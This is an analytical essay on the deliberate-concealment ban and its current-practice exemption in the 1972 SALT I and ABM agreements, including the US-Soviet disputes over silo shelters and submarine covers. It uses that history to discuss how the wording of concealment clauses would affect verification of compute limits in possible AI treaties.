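# Usual-practice exemptions and grandfathering in AI anti-concealment clauses

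## Background: concealment bans and the exemption for current practices

In Article V(3) of the *SALT I Interim Agreement*, signed in Moscow on May 26, 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised "not to use deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". National technical means (NTM) are a state's own remote monitoring tools, such as satellites and radars, that it uses to check another state's compliance without entering its territory. The paragraph's second sentence limits the promise: "This obligation shall not require changes in current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices." The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (ABM Treaty), signed the same day, repeats both sentences in its Article XII(3).

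The first sentence is a concealment ban, which forbids each government from deliberately hiding anything if that makes it harder for the other's satellites to check compliance. The second is a usual-practice exemption, which lets both governments keep building, assembling, converting and overhauling weapons as they already do, even if this hides something. For example, if a shipyard has always fitted out submarines under a roof, the text on its face lets the yard keep the roof, even though it stops satellites from counting missile tubes. The American delegation was aware of this kind of case, and six days before the signing it stated for the record how important Article V was to it for the fitting out and berthing of submarines.

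The same two sentences are now relevant to artificial intelligence. Researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit the training of the most powerful AI models, and a state that signed one would want to check that the others were complying. But the data centers where training happens already hide most of their work from outsiders through guards, encryption, machines shared by many customers, and confidentiality contracts. Their operators adopted these practices for commercial and security reasons, not to hide anything from a treaty partner. A concealment ban with no exemption could make it unclear whether any of these practices were allowed, while an exemption copied from 1972 might protect so many of them that the ban would prohibit very little.

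### Checking from a distance

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) took two and a half years to produce the 1972 agreements, and verification was a problem throughout. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a State Department history, describes intensive research into verification methods that needed no access to the other side's territory. Satellite imaging replaced people on the ground, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022).

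This way of checking suits limits on things that a camera can count. The Interim Agreement barred the two sides from starting to build new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after July 1, 1972, and its protocol capped missile launchers on submarines at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. Silos and submarines are easy to count because they are large, few and slow to build. Other provisions were harder to check. The two sides agreed not to enlarge their silos "significantly" while modernizing them, and the heads of the delegations agreed that this allowed an increase of no more than 10 to 15 percent. An analyst can measure a change of that size only with a clear view of the silo, so a cover over the construction work can prevent the measurement.

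The three paragraphs of Article V protect each side's ability to verify the other's compliance. The first commits each side to using its NTM within the bounds of international law, which in effect made reconnaissance satellites a legitimate way of checking. The text does not list the means, so neither government had to describe its spy satellites. The second paragraph forbids interference with those means, for example by jamming a satellite or blinding it with a laser. A government could still hide a silo under a tarpaulin without interfering with a satellite, so the third paragraph bans concealment.

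Satellite images left some questions open, so the ABM Treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), a private US-Soviet body for discussing compliance. The Interim Agreement used the same body. Each country sent a commissioner, an executive officer and a delegation, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and the SCC had no power to impose sanctions. Its tasks under Article XIII included ambiguous situations, information that either side chose to volunteer, and "unintended interference with national technical means of verification". This last task fits the concealment ban, which covered only "deliberate" concealment and so left accidental interference for the two sides to discuss.

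The record of those conversations is favorable but one-sided. A narrative written from the American side, which accompanies the treaty text in Fredsakademiet's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, dates the SCC to a memorandum of December 21, 1972. It reports that every Soviet activity the United States questioned there either stopped or was no longer a concern once more information arrived. It gives no outcome for the questions the Soviet Union raised, which included the shelters over American Minuteman missile silos. It also doesn't separate the cases where Soviet conduct changed from those where an explanation was enough. That distinction matters for a usual-practice exemption because a party can explain that "we have always done it this way" and continue the practice unchanged.

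### Exempting a practice and exempting a thing

A new rule can exempt what people are used to doing or what they already own. These exemptions work differently over time, though they are easy to confuse because both look like concessions to the past.

A usual-practice exemption protects a way of working. For example, a town might forbid shopkeepers to cover their windows, so that inspectors can look in from the street, but let them keep lowering their shutters at closing time. Because the exemption covers the practice, a shop that opens next year may lower its shutters too, unless the town provides otherwise.

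Grandfathering exempts things that existed before a set date, such as equipment, sites or contracts. For example, a city that bans wood stoves in homes from January 1 may let people keep the stoves they already have. Stoves installed from that date on are not exempt, so the number of exempt stoves can only fall as the old ones wear out.

SALT I contains both a grandfathering provision and a usual-practice exemption. An agreed statement attached to the Interim Agreement grandfathered land-based launchers that were under active construction on the day of signature, allowing the parties to complete them. In principle, an official could have listed every launcher it covered. No such list could have settled what the usual-practice exemption in Article V(3) covered, because the agreement allowed new submarines as replacements for older launchers. A yard might lay down a hull in 1975 that did not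 exist in 1972 and still claim the right to build it under the existing roof.

Both exemptions depend on a cut-off date that determines what counts as existing or current. They work better with a baseline, an agreed record of what existed on that date. A count is enough for things, but a baseline of practices has to describe how each yard or factory worked, which is harder to write and may itself be secret. The 1972 exemption has no such record in the treaty text, and no date except the one implied by the word "current".

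The difference between grandfathering and a usual-practice exemption is greater in an expanding industry. Suppose an AI agreement took effect in 2027 and an operator opened a data center in 2028. Grandfathering would not cover the building, but a usual-practice exemption might well cover the way the operator encrypts its customers' data there and in every later building.

### What an AI agreement would measure

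The most discussed form of limit is a compute threshold, a limit on AI training stated as a total number of arithmetic operations. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. A similar unit, FLOP/s, measures speed in operations per second. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, uses "compute threshold" more broadly, for any amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible, which can be stated as a total or a speed. Under that approach, a verifier has to account for all compute above the threshold, so the agreement must also specify which chips count.

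An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do many such operations in parallel. *How to Catch a GPU* covers only these chips, not consumer graphics cards or ordinary central processors, though it acknowledges that someone still has to find out whether those could be used to break an agreement. Because chips differ greatly in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents. The unit is named after Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that performs roughly 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training. A chip 2.5 times as fast counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. Many chips run much faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so the conversion depends on the number format, and a treaty that used the unit would have to specify one.

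A verifier can approximate the operations in a training run by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed of each, the fraction of that peak they achieve, and the duration in seconds. Suppose an agreement capped training at 10^26 FLOP. A site drawing 100 megawatts could power roughly 70,000 H100s, which would reach the cap in about six weeks at 40 percent of their peak speed. The same site could also spend the whole year answering users' requests without training a model.

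Verifiers would care about data centers because large training runs need many chips close together, with enough power and cooling to run them, and such sites are hard to hide. Images from above would not be enough on their own. To help find undeclared sites, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using satellite and aerial images, including infrared ones, along with records from firms that supply data centers with specialized parts and inspections of suspect buildings. The commentary to a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), says intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centers are.

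A verifier who finds a site can estimate how many chips it holds, and so the most they could do, but cannot tell what workload they are running. The 1972 agreement limited objects that could be photographed, such as silos and submarines, whereas a compute threshold limits an activity inside a building. A satellite image may look the same whether the workload is permitted or forbidden.

Verifying an AI agreement would require more than national technical means (NTM). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) judges that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centers, can often substitute for them. If this is right, a concealment ban that protects only "verification by national technical means" would cover what can be observed from outside a data center and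 miss most of what matters. A ban that also protected inspections would apply inside the data center, where it would affect operators' ordinary security and privacy practices. Both the case for an exemption and the danger in one come from this wider kind of ban.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and have endorsed some general principles, but they have published no limit on training. The talks date from Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) describes. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' wording. Each government announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence",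 President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI". One text has the next exchange due "by" November and the other "in" November. These differences would matter little in a press release but could matter in a treaty with two equally authentic texts, like those of 1972.

The incident channel is the closest thing the two countries have to an SCC, but the resemblance is slight. The SCC had a text with numerical limits to apply, whereas the quoted announcements contain no limit that anyone could check for compliance.

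The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterwards that both sides favored at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which also quotes him as opposing strong regulation. In the Chinese account, Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control. That account mentions neither verification nor a session of the new dialogue. A day after the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither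 government has explained how that would work, Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Compliance would be hard to verify by any means, especially by satellite.

Britain's proposal comes a little closer to verification. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact", which Andy Burnham hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Developers would report incidents quickly and be open about risks, and independent experts could check how developers manage those risks. These measures apply to companies, and the announcement does not provide for states to monitor one another or mention NTM or concealment. The Compact has no published text yet, so it could still include such provisions.

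The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is binding, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, excludes national defense, and relies on the parties' own reports. A concealment clause for AI may exist somewhere among the many United Nations processes and smaller bilateral deals. But the US-China announcements and the British proposal, the efforts closest to an agreement among the leading AI powers, show no sign of one. The available treaty language on the subject comes from researchers' drafts. The 2025 *International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would put large clusters of chips under monitoring, and its commentary compares one of its paragraphs to the arms control rule against interfering with another state's NTM.

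## How the wording of the SALT I exemption works

An AI agreement that borrowed the 1972 wording would also have its ambiguities, at least one of which American officials had noticed months before the signing. The exemption in Article V(3) had almost no effect in an earlier draft, but changing one adjective in the ban gave it one.

### From "special" to "deliberate"

In the summer of 1971 the Soviet negotiators wanted to ban "special" concealment, and the Americans were unsure what the word meant. In a one-page note dated September 3, the CIA (1971) concluded that it meant acts done solely to conceal. The next sentence of the draft said the ban "shall not extend to current construction, assembly or overhaul practices". The CIA thought "special" made the ban very weak and this exemption redundant. For example, a shipyard may build submarines in a hall partly because of the weather, so the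 hall would not be "special" concealment and would need no exemption. It is unclear from the note which side wrote the exemption.

The wording changed in three places before the signing. One change replaced "special" with "deliberate", which is broader because a deliberate act can have more than one purpose. A ministry that roofs a dock partly against snow and partly against cameras has deliberately hidden the dock, even though concealment was not its only purpose. Once the ban could cover such roofs, the exemption was no longer redundant and might be their only protection.

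The second change replaced "shall not extend to" with "shall not require changes in". The old wording put current practices outside the ban, while the new wording only limits what the ban can require. Suppose a yard has always rolled its hulls into the open to install the missile tubes, and then starts hanging nets over the hulls. Removing the nets would not change the yard's current practice, so the exemption would not protect them. The exemption would probably fail under the old wording too, since the nets are not a current practice. But the old wording would have made it easier to argue that submarine construction as a whole lay outside the ban.

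The third change added "conversion" to the list. Article II of the Interim Agreement forbids converting launchers for light or older missiles into launchers for modern heavy ones. A state that usually did its conversion work under cover could therefore claim an exemption for hiding an activity that the other side needed to check.

The declassified American documents do not settle who asked for any of these changes. The State Department says its published collection had no room for the full minutes of many meetings of the Verification Panel, the committee Henry Kissinger chaired to work out American positions. Its *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting* (1971), for example, gives only the conclusions of the meeting of November 3, 1971. Officials were then still studying whether to include submarines in the freeze.

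The documents show that the Americans cared about covered shipyards. In the National Security Council's *Further Instructions for the Strategic Arms Limitations Talks at Helsinki (SALT V)* (1971), Kissinger passed on President Nixon's decision that the verification provision for offensive weapons should deal explicitly with covered facilities for naval vessels. The signed text has no such language. Instead, the Americans made their own statement for the record, which appears under the heading "Covered Facilities" in the published *SALT I Interim Agreement* and mentions only fitting out and berthing. Both normally happen after a submarine has left its construction hall. The delegation may have accepted by then that Soviet yards would go on building hulls indoors, though this is a guess from the wording. The statement bound only the Americans. Perry (1977), in *Breakout Warning*, a Rand Corporation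 study for the US arms control agency, concluded that unilateral interpretations of the agreements had no weight.

According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting* for June 1972, the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, recalled a Soviet complaint that the Americans were trying to interfere with Soviet naval construction practices. That dispute was about when the construction of a submarine begins, not about roofs, but the wording of the complaint is close to the treaty's, which makes it plausible that the Soviet side wanted the exemption for its shipyards.

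Secrecy about satellites also discouraged precise drafting, since negotiators who would not name the satellites were unlikely to specify which roofs could block their view. In an October 1971 address, printed in the CIA's *Strategic Arms Limitation Intel*, the agency's director explained that the Soviets would not agree explicitly to anything that looked like it infringed their territorial sovereignty. He expected a treaty to use the phrase "national technical means" instead. The CIA also wanted to keep details of its own satellites from the Soviets.

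### The clause as a test

Read together, the two sentences of Article V(3) ban a measure if all of the following are true:

- it is deliberate concealment;
- it impedes verification, by national technical means, of compliance with a provision of the agreement;
- it is not a current practice of construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul.

The word **"deliberate"** presumably refers to the government's intent, not the shipyard manager's, because the promise binds "each Party". It excludes accidents, but it doesn't make clear whether the government must have built a roof only to conceal, partly to conceal, or merely knowing that it would block the view. The agreement also doesn't specify what would count as proof. Without the other side's files, an accuser would have to infer intent from circumstances, such as when the cover went up, whether it suits the government's stated purpose, and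 whether it stayed up after the work ended.

Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner on the SCC, thought this vagueness was an advantage. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), he told senators that the United States had been smart not to define deliberate concealment too closely. He argued that specific limits can invite the other side to design around them, while general language leaves more room to challenge what it does. He was thinking particularly of telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight. His argument is convincing for a government that wants to open a discussion, but vague language helps less if the discussion turns into a dispute, because the accused government can exploit it too.

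Article V(3) uses the word "impede", which is weaker than "prevent", so a cover that only delays verification might count as impeding it. The June 1972 minutes show why a delay could matter. The Soviet Union claimed 48 missile submarines at sea or under construction, which would mean 768 launchers if each carried 16. Bruce Clarke of the CIA thought that 10 to 13 of the boats might carry only 12, which would lower the total by 40 to 52. The difference mattered because the Soviet Union had to give up older launchers as its total rose above 740. Clarke did not blame roofs for the uncertainty, and Gardiner Tucker of the Defense Department pointed out that the Americans could keep track of the submarines once they went to sea. A roof would in that case delay an accurate count by months but not prevent it. Article V(3) does not specify how long a delay must be to impede verification.

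The ban protects only the verification of what the agreement limits. In *Breakout*, a draft written for the arms control agency, William Harris of Rand stressed how much this leaves open to concealment. For example, the Interim Agreement limits fixed land-based launchers, and the United States had dropped its proposal to ban mobile ones. Hiding a mobile launcher therefore did not impede any verification that the clause protected, although the rival government would very much have wanted to know about it.

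Whether a practice impedes verification also depends on the technology. The early American satellites could at best distinguish objects about eight meters across, according to Perry, while those of 1977 could show which cars carried license plates. A canvas over a small piece of equipment hid nothing the early cameras could have seen, but in 1977 it might have hidden evidence of a violation. So an unchanged practice can start to impede verification, and the exemption then matters more than it did when the parties signed.

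The exemption sets no date for "**current**", although other provisions of the agreement have dates, such as the date of signature for counting submarines. In the talks, the Americans had also proposed July 31, 1971, as a freeze date for new construction, according to a summary of positions that the CIA has released. The day of signature is the best candidate, because both delegations agreed to observe the obligations from that day and Harris treated May 1972 as the dividing line for concealment already in effect. If "current" instead meant current at the time of a dispute, a government could start hiding something new, keep it up for a year or two and then claim the exemption, which would soon leave the ban with very little effect.

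The clause gives no reason to prefer defining a "practice" by its type of activity, purpose, size or frequency. Suppose that in 1972 a yard stretched canvas over one dock every winter to keep off the snow, and that by 1975 it covered six docks all year. If the type of activity defines the practice, nothing has changed, because the yard still covers docks with canvas. If the purpose defines it, the yard needs a reason other than snow for the canvas in July. If size or frequency defines it, the practice has grown from one dock to six, and from one season to the whole year. The choice of definition mattered at the time, because Perry reported that Soviet concealment and deception had increased after 1968 and become still more widespread after 1972.

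Graybeal recommended comparing normal Soviet practices with possible "altered" ones when looking for cheating, and he thought American intelligence was doing this well. The exemption called for the same comparison, but the agreement contained no baseline, so each government had to rely on its own idea of what was normal.

The four listed words were not entirely clear either. Two weeks after the signing, American officials were still discussing when construction of a submarine begins. According to minutes the State Department later published, Lieutenant General Royal Allison, the military's representative, told the Verification Panel that the Soviets defined it as beginning when the hull arrived in the construction hall. Clarke added that hull sections for the next boat were lined up outside, which means the Americans could see them. Under the Soviet definition, construction of that boat had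 not begun, so a new cover over the sections would be hard to defend as a construction practice.

**Burden of proof.** Lawyers often expect whoever relies on an exception to prove that it applies. Under that rule, the accuser would have to show that a measure was deliberate and impeded verification, and the accused would have to show that it was an old practice of a listed kind. Article V sets no rule on the burden of proof, and the SCC had no judge to apply one.

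Both governments also had reasons to withhold evidence. Proving that a roof impeded verification would reveal something about what the accuser's satellites could see. The accused government would have to describe how a secret shipyard worked in 1972 to prove that its practice was old. Graybeal considered Soviet uncertainty about American monitoring one of the best deterrents to cheating, and he warned against letting the Soviets use the SCC to collect intelligence. He also said that he knew of no case in which the need to protect sources had kept the United States from raising and defending its position, though raising a complaint takes less evidence than proving it.

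### Two readings of the exemption

On the clarifying reading, the exemption might only make clear that ordinary ways of building and repairing weapons are not "deliberate" concealment, so it protects nothing that the first sentence forbids. On the permissive reading, the exemption is independent of the ban and allows a current practice of a listed kind even if the government adopted it to hide something and it impedes verification.

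The readings give different results in the following invented case. In 1969 a ministry orders a shipyard to install missile tubes under a canopy, and the only reason given in the written order is to stop foreign satellites from counting the tubes. The yard follows the order on every submarine it builds. In 1973 an official defects and takes a copy of the order abroad. The concealment is now provably deliberate, and it impedes verification of the limit on submarine launchers. On the clarifying reading, the canopy must come down, because the order rebuts the presumption that an ordinary practice is innocent. On the permissive reading, it can stay, because the yard was already building submarines this way in 1972.

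Both readings would allow the canopy if the ministry had put it up in 1969 only to keep off snow, and both would forbid it if the ministry had first put it up in 1974 to hide the tubes. The readings give different results only for old practices with a proven intent to conceal, which may seem rare because intent is so hard to prove. But the choice of reading also affects what the two sides argue about. Under the clarifying reading, a government can be challenged on the purpose of any old practice, while under the permissive reading, purpose is irrelevant once the government has shown that the practice is old enough.

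The CIA's note is the best support for the clarifying reading, because a sentence that adds nothing to a ban can only be there for reassurance. But the note is about a draft that banned "special" concealment. The negotiators then chose a broader word and kept the exemption, so there were now practices for it to permit. The final wording also says that the obligation requires no changes in current practices, without limiting this to innocent ones. The permissive reading therefore fits the signed text better, although evidence of what the negotiators intended could still change that.

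The Rand analysts also leaned toward the permissive reading. Harris wrote that earlier cover, camouflage and deception practices "that were allowed to continue" had eroded the protection against concealment. He went further than the text does, since one of his examples, a Soviet system for controlling emissions and observation, is not obviously a construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practice. Perry (1977), in *The Faces of Verification*, called the exemption a "grandfather clause" and noted an American perception that the Soviets had taken unfair advantage of it. The label is loose because the clause exempts practices, not things, but it suits the permissive reading, since a practice needs grandfathering only if the rule would otherwise forbid it. Perry also warned that a government could justify concealment under the construction wording or disguise it as harmless building work.

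### What the list leaves out

The four listed activities do not include testing, deployment, storage, transport or training. A government that has always hidden its missile tests therefore cannot claim the exemption for them. The other side would still have to show that the concealment was deliberate and that it impeded verification of some limit. An agreed statement sets such a limit for test ranges by ruling out any significant increase in the number of test and training launchers.

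The omission matters most for testing. Perry noted that satellites cannot detect much of a missile's development and production, but that tests are somewhat harder to conceal. He estimated that developing and deploying a new intercontinental missile takes four to eight years, so a good view of the tests could give years of warning. In 1975 Kissinger listed concealment at missile test and production facilities as a single compliance issue, according to a record in the Ford Library. The exemption treats the two kinds of site differently, since its list includes assembling missiles in a factory but not flying them from a test range.

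The boundary can be hard to draw because one site can host several activities. Building a new launcher at a test range is construction, so a cover over the building work might be exempt until the work ends and testing begins. A cover over a launcher in service is not exempt, but it might become exempt while the launcher is being overhauled. A government could then keep the cover in place by prolonging the overhaul.

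## Disputes over concealment under SALT I

The longest dispute over Article V(3) was about environmental shelters, the temporary buildings that American crews put over Minuteman missile silos to keep out the weather while they worked. Minuteman missiles made up most of the American land-based force. The Soviet Union first objected to the shelters in 1973. The United States stopped using them in May 1979, a year and a half after the Interim Agreement's original five-year term had ended.

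### The Minuteman shelters

The fullest account of the U.S. silo shelters is a State Department compliance report of July 1979, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with its hearing on SALT I. From 1962 through 1972, crews used shelters of either 300 or 700 square feet while building the silos and later while modernizing them. In 1973 the United States introduced prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet for modernizing the silos and hardening them against nearby nuclear explosions. Between four and twelve of these stood over silos at any one time, each for ten days to four weeks depending on the weather.

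The new shelters were almost four times the size of the largest old ones and nine times the size of the smallest. Twelve of them hid just over 1 percent of the 1,054 launchers in the American land-based force at once, but the crews moved from silo to silo. If each shelter stood for four weeks and then went straight to the next site, the twelve would cover about 150 silos in a year. Soviet analysts could therefore expect to lose sight of a large part of the force, a few silos at a time, and always while work was going on.

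The timing mattered because the two sides had agreed to limit how much silos could be enlarged. Satellite photographs taken before the shelter went up and after it came down would probably have shown a much wider opening, but a deeper shaft is harder to detect once the lid is back on. There is no evidence that the United States was secretly enlarging its silos, but the shelters made it harder for the Soviet Union to confirm that it wasn't.

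The Soviet government complained about the shelters in diplomatic notes in 1973 and in the SCC in January 1975, arguing that they could be classified as deliberate concealment and that the Americans should stop using them. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, also raised them with President Ford at their Vladivostok meeting in November 1974. The United States answered that the shelters were strictly for environmental protection. A Defense Department paper, passed on in the White House memorandum *SALT Compliance* (Connor, 1976), explains that silo hardening involved curing concrete and certain kinds of welding, which required controlled conditions.

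American officials were less comfortable in private. *Meeting of the National Security Council* (Kissinger, 1975) briefed Ford for a discussion of compliance on March 5, 1975. According to the minutes, Kissinger told the meeting that he was uneasy about the covers and that "all hell would break loose" if the Americans saw the Soviets using them. General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that the United States had always used them, then admitted that they "get bigger as we go along".

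As a remedy, Brown also suggested that crews could take the roofs off during daylight in good weather, which would cost about $750,000 and leave the silos open for twelve hours a day. An ordinary satellite camera needs daylight and a clear sky, which is also when builders can best do without a roof, so the shelters could still have kept out rain and snow while hiding much less.

In early 1977 the United States cut the size of its missile silo shelters by almost 50 percent, after the two governments had explicitly confirmed their common view that neither should cover silos with shelters that impede verification. The Soviets replied that the smaller shelters still impeded it. Their objection had some merit, because a shelter of roughly 1,400 square feet was still about twice the size of the largest one in use before 1973. The United States insisted that it had always complied and needed to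 do nothing more.

The 1977 common understanding is stricter than Article V(3), which bans only deliberate concealment and exempts current practices. The understanding, as the State Department summarized it, has neither qualification. Under that wording, a shelter's purpose and age do not matter if it impedes verification.

The United States gave up the shelters after the Soviet Union gained a new reason for wanting to see the silos. SALT II, then under negotiation, would set separate limits on missiles with several independently aimed warheads, which Minuteman III carried but Minuteman II did not. In November 1978 the Soviet negotiators said that they had trouble telling the two kinds of launcher apart and that the shelters made this worse. The Americans said they were prepared to give up the shelters, and did so in May 1979, a month before the signing of SALT II, which bans them. Brown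 had expected the program to continue until 1982, but Fred Iklé, then the head of the arms control agency, had told the same 1975 meeting that the United States could do without the shelters.

### Whether the practice was still "current"

In the State Department's account, the United States argued that a shelter against the weather is not deliberate concealment, relying on the terms of the ban rather than on the exemption. It could also have invoked the exemption by arguing that it had been covering silos since 1962 and that Article V(3) did not require it to change. Brown's remark in the 1975 meeting comes close to this argument, but there is no sign in the published summaries that American delegates made it in the SCC.

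How well the exemption would have protected the larger American shelters depends on how the practice is defined. If the practice was covering silos against the weather during building work, a shelter of 2,700 square feet continued it. If the definition includes size, the practice in May 1972 was a shelter of no more than 700 square feet. The exemption would then not have prevented a return to that size, because this would only have undone a change the United States made after signing. The Americans could have replied that hardening was a bigger job and needed more room. But on that argument the exemption would expand with every new construction program and the word "current" would limit very little, so the definition that includes size fits the text better.

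The accounts also conflict on the date. The State Department dated the large shelters to 1973, while the Defense Department paper that Connor forwarded dates eight shelters of a new design to 1972. If these eight were the large shelters, the United States could have called them current practice only if they already stood over silos on May 26, and neither account gives a month. A baseline recording the shelters' dimensions on the day of signature would have settled the question.

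The defense based on purpose had a weakness too. The United States knew from the first Soviet note in 1973 that the Soviets considered their view blocked. If "deliberate" covers anything a government does knowing that it will hide something, the weather explains why the Americans first put up the shelters but does not excuse keeping them unchanged for another four years. If the word requires a wish to hide, the American defense holds, since nobody has produced evidence that the United States had such a wish.

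### Soviet nets, sheds and decoys

The United States also had complaints. The State Department reported that Soviet concealment around strategic weapons programs increased substantially during 1974. It did not prevent the United States from verifying the agreements, but officials feared that it could if it kept spreading. Kissinger told Ford that over the previous year the Americans had seen canvas and nets over equipment and launch pads at two missile test ranges, covers over a missile store at a range for testing missile defenses, sheds over railway sidings at a missile factory, covers over submarine hull sections, and dummy submarines.

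At the meeting, CIA director William Colby showed Ford a photograph of a bent rubber dummy submarine and guessed that it was a decoy for bombers. Kissinger did not know what it violated. Article V(3) bans concealment, and a decoy conceals nothing unless a real submarine is hidden at the same time. Carl Duckett, another CIA official, suggested that the Soviets might plan to float the dummy outside and keep the real submarine indoors.

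At a special session of the SCC in January and February 1975, the United States asked the Soviet Union to stop its concealment at the three test ranges and the Severodvinsk shipyard. The Soviet side denied that any of the examples violated the agreements or that concealment was expanding. It also claimed that activities at test ranges were outside the Interim Agreement, and in at least one case it said it could not find the activity in question.

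The claim about test ranges was stronger than it sounds, because the Americans thought some of the nets were hiding a new mobile missile, which SALT I did not limit. Colby told Ford that the cover was an ambiguity, not a violation. Duckett added that similar nets had been in place before SALT I, so the Soviets could also argue that they had not changed their practices. That argument would have been weaker, because testing is not one of the four activities in the exemption.

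The sheds at the missile factory show a similar gap. Kissinger's briefing called them "clearly intended to deny photographic coverage", which makes them the best example of deliberate concealment on the list. They were also apparently new, so they could hardly count as a practice of 1972. But the Interim Agreement limited launchers, not missile production, so it is unclear what verification the sheds impeded. The sheds were not at any of the four sites Kissinger said the Americans had named in the SCC.

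In April 1975 the United States closed the discussion, after its analysts concluded that some of the earlier practices had ended and that concealment no longer appeared to be expanding. The American commissioner promised not to reopen the subject as long as Soviet actions remained consistent with the agreements. The complaint may have had some effect, since Kissinger's briefing, written three weeks after the special session, already mentioned intelligence that the Soviets might have cut back. But the Soviets might also have needed fewer nets because a test program had finished its flights.

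By asking whether concealment was expanding, the United States in effect accepted the existing amount as a baseline and objected to increases. This was looser than the treaty because it tolerated covers at test ranges, which the exemption does not include, and covers first put up in 1973 or 1974, as long as they did not increase in number.

In early 1977, the Americans saw a large net over a silo launcher at a Soviet test range. This time they could cite a limit on silo dimensions, because the silo was being converted and the net could hide a change in its size. The United States raised the issue in the SALT II talks, arguing that such a cover could reduce the confidence on which arms limits depend. The Soviet Union replied that the Interim Agreement did not apply to the activity, and then removed the net.

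The exemption, which lists "conversion", might have given the Soviets a better answer, but to use it they would have had to reveal how they worked at a secret test range in 1972. They could deny that the agreement applied without revealing this. The American argument was also awkward, because it applied equally to a shelter over a Minuteman silo. The United States halved its own shelters in the same period, though the State Department did not describe the two steps as a trade.

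### Covered submarines and berthing tunnels

The only clear case of a government relying on the exemption in the SCC concerned submarines. When the United States complained in 1975 about covers over hull sections, the Soviet side replied that its construction of missile submarines conformed to past practices and that American shipyards also made extensive use of covers. The Defense Department paper forwarded by Connor paraphrases the reply, so it is uncertain whether the Soviet delegates quoted the second sentence of Article V(3), but they did appeal to the past construction practices that sentence protects. The accounts of these confidential exchanges are American summaries, and either side may have used the argument on other occasions.

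The Americans could not easily reject this argument, because they relied on the same sentence. Kissinger told Ford in his briefing that the United States had overhauled submarines in covered facilities for years and was not required to stop. During the meeting, he remarked that the United States also built its submarines in sheds.

It is less clear whether the Soviet claim was true. The hull sections that Clarke of the CIA mentioned in June 1972 were apparently standing uncovered outdoors, so the covers may have come later. If they did, covering sections outdoors was a new practice, even though building submarines indoors was not. The comparison with American yards is a good reply to the accusation, but it does not show that the covers were already usual in Soviet yards. The United States nevertheless closed the subject in April 1975 and, as far as the declassified papers show, did not get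 the hull covers removed.

The covers do not seem to have made the count much less accurate. At the 1979 hearing, Raymond McCrory of the CIA described a case from 1975, when Soviet submarine launchers passed the threshold of 740 for retiring older ones. American intelligence expected the Soviets to report an excess of 6 launchers, and noted that one more submarine might have started its sea trials. The Soviets reported 23, and the Americans checked and found that figure correct. The American estimate had been off by about one submarine's worth of launchers.

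Nine years later, Senator James McClure of Idaho made broader charges in *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements* (McClure, 1984), which put a long list of alleged violations into the *Congressional Record*. The alleged violations of the Interim Agreement include concealing submarine construction and berthing, using dummy submarines, and building berthing tunnels. The list gives no dates, places or sources for any of these. Some of it matches the declassified record, which shows that officials discussed hull covers and dummies in 1975. The berthing tunnels do not appear in the 1975 and 1976 papers or in the State Department's 1979 report.

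McClure printed President Reagan's official report on Soviet noncompliance next to his own list. The report covers seven issues, and none is the concealment of submarines. The closest finding concerns the encryption of missile test data under SALT II. The omission does not clear the Soviet Union, because Reagan's officials were still studying other issues, but the administration was willing to accuse the Soviets of violations and did not include this one. A longer catalog, *Soviet noncompliance*, lists only one issue under the Interim Agreement, the use of facilities at former missile sites.

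Legally, though, the tunnels would be the more serious charge. Berthing a finished submarine is not construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul, so the exemption would not protect a tunnel that hid submarines in port. Using such tunnels was also one of the two activities the American delegation singled out in its statement before the signing. The accuser would still have to show that the tunnel impeded the count of launchers, which would be difficult if satellites had already seen the submarine at sea. The published evidence is also weakest for the tunnels and strongest for the hull covers, which the exemption may have allowed.

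### Settling complaints in private

When American intelligence analysts suspected concealment, they reported it to an interagency working group, and often a committee of senior officials also reviewed it before the president decided whether to raise it with the Soviets. The SCC then discussed it privately in Geneva. Its regulations allowed it to publish its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed.

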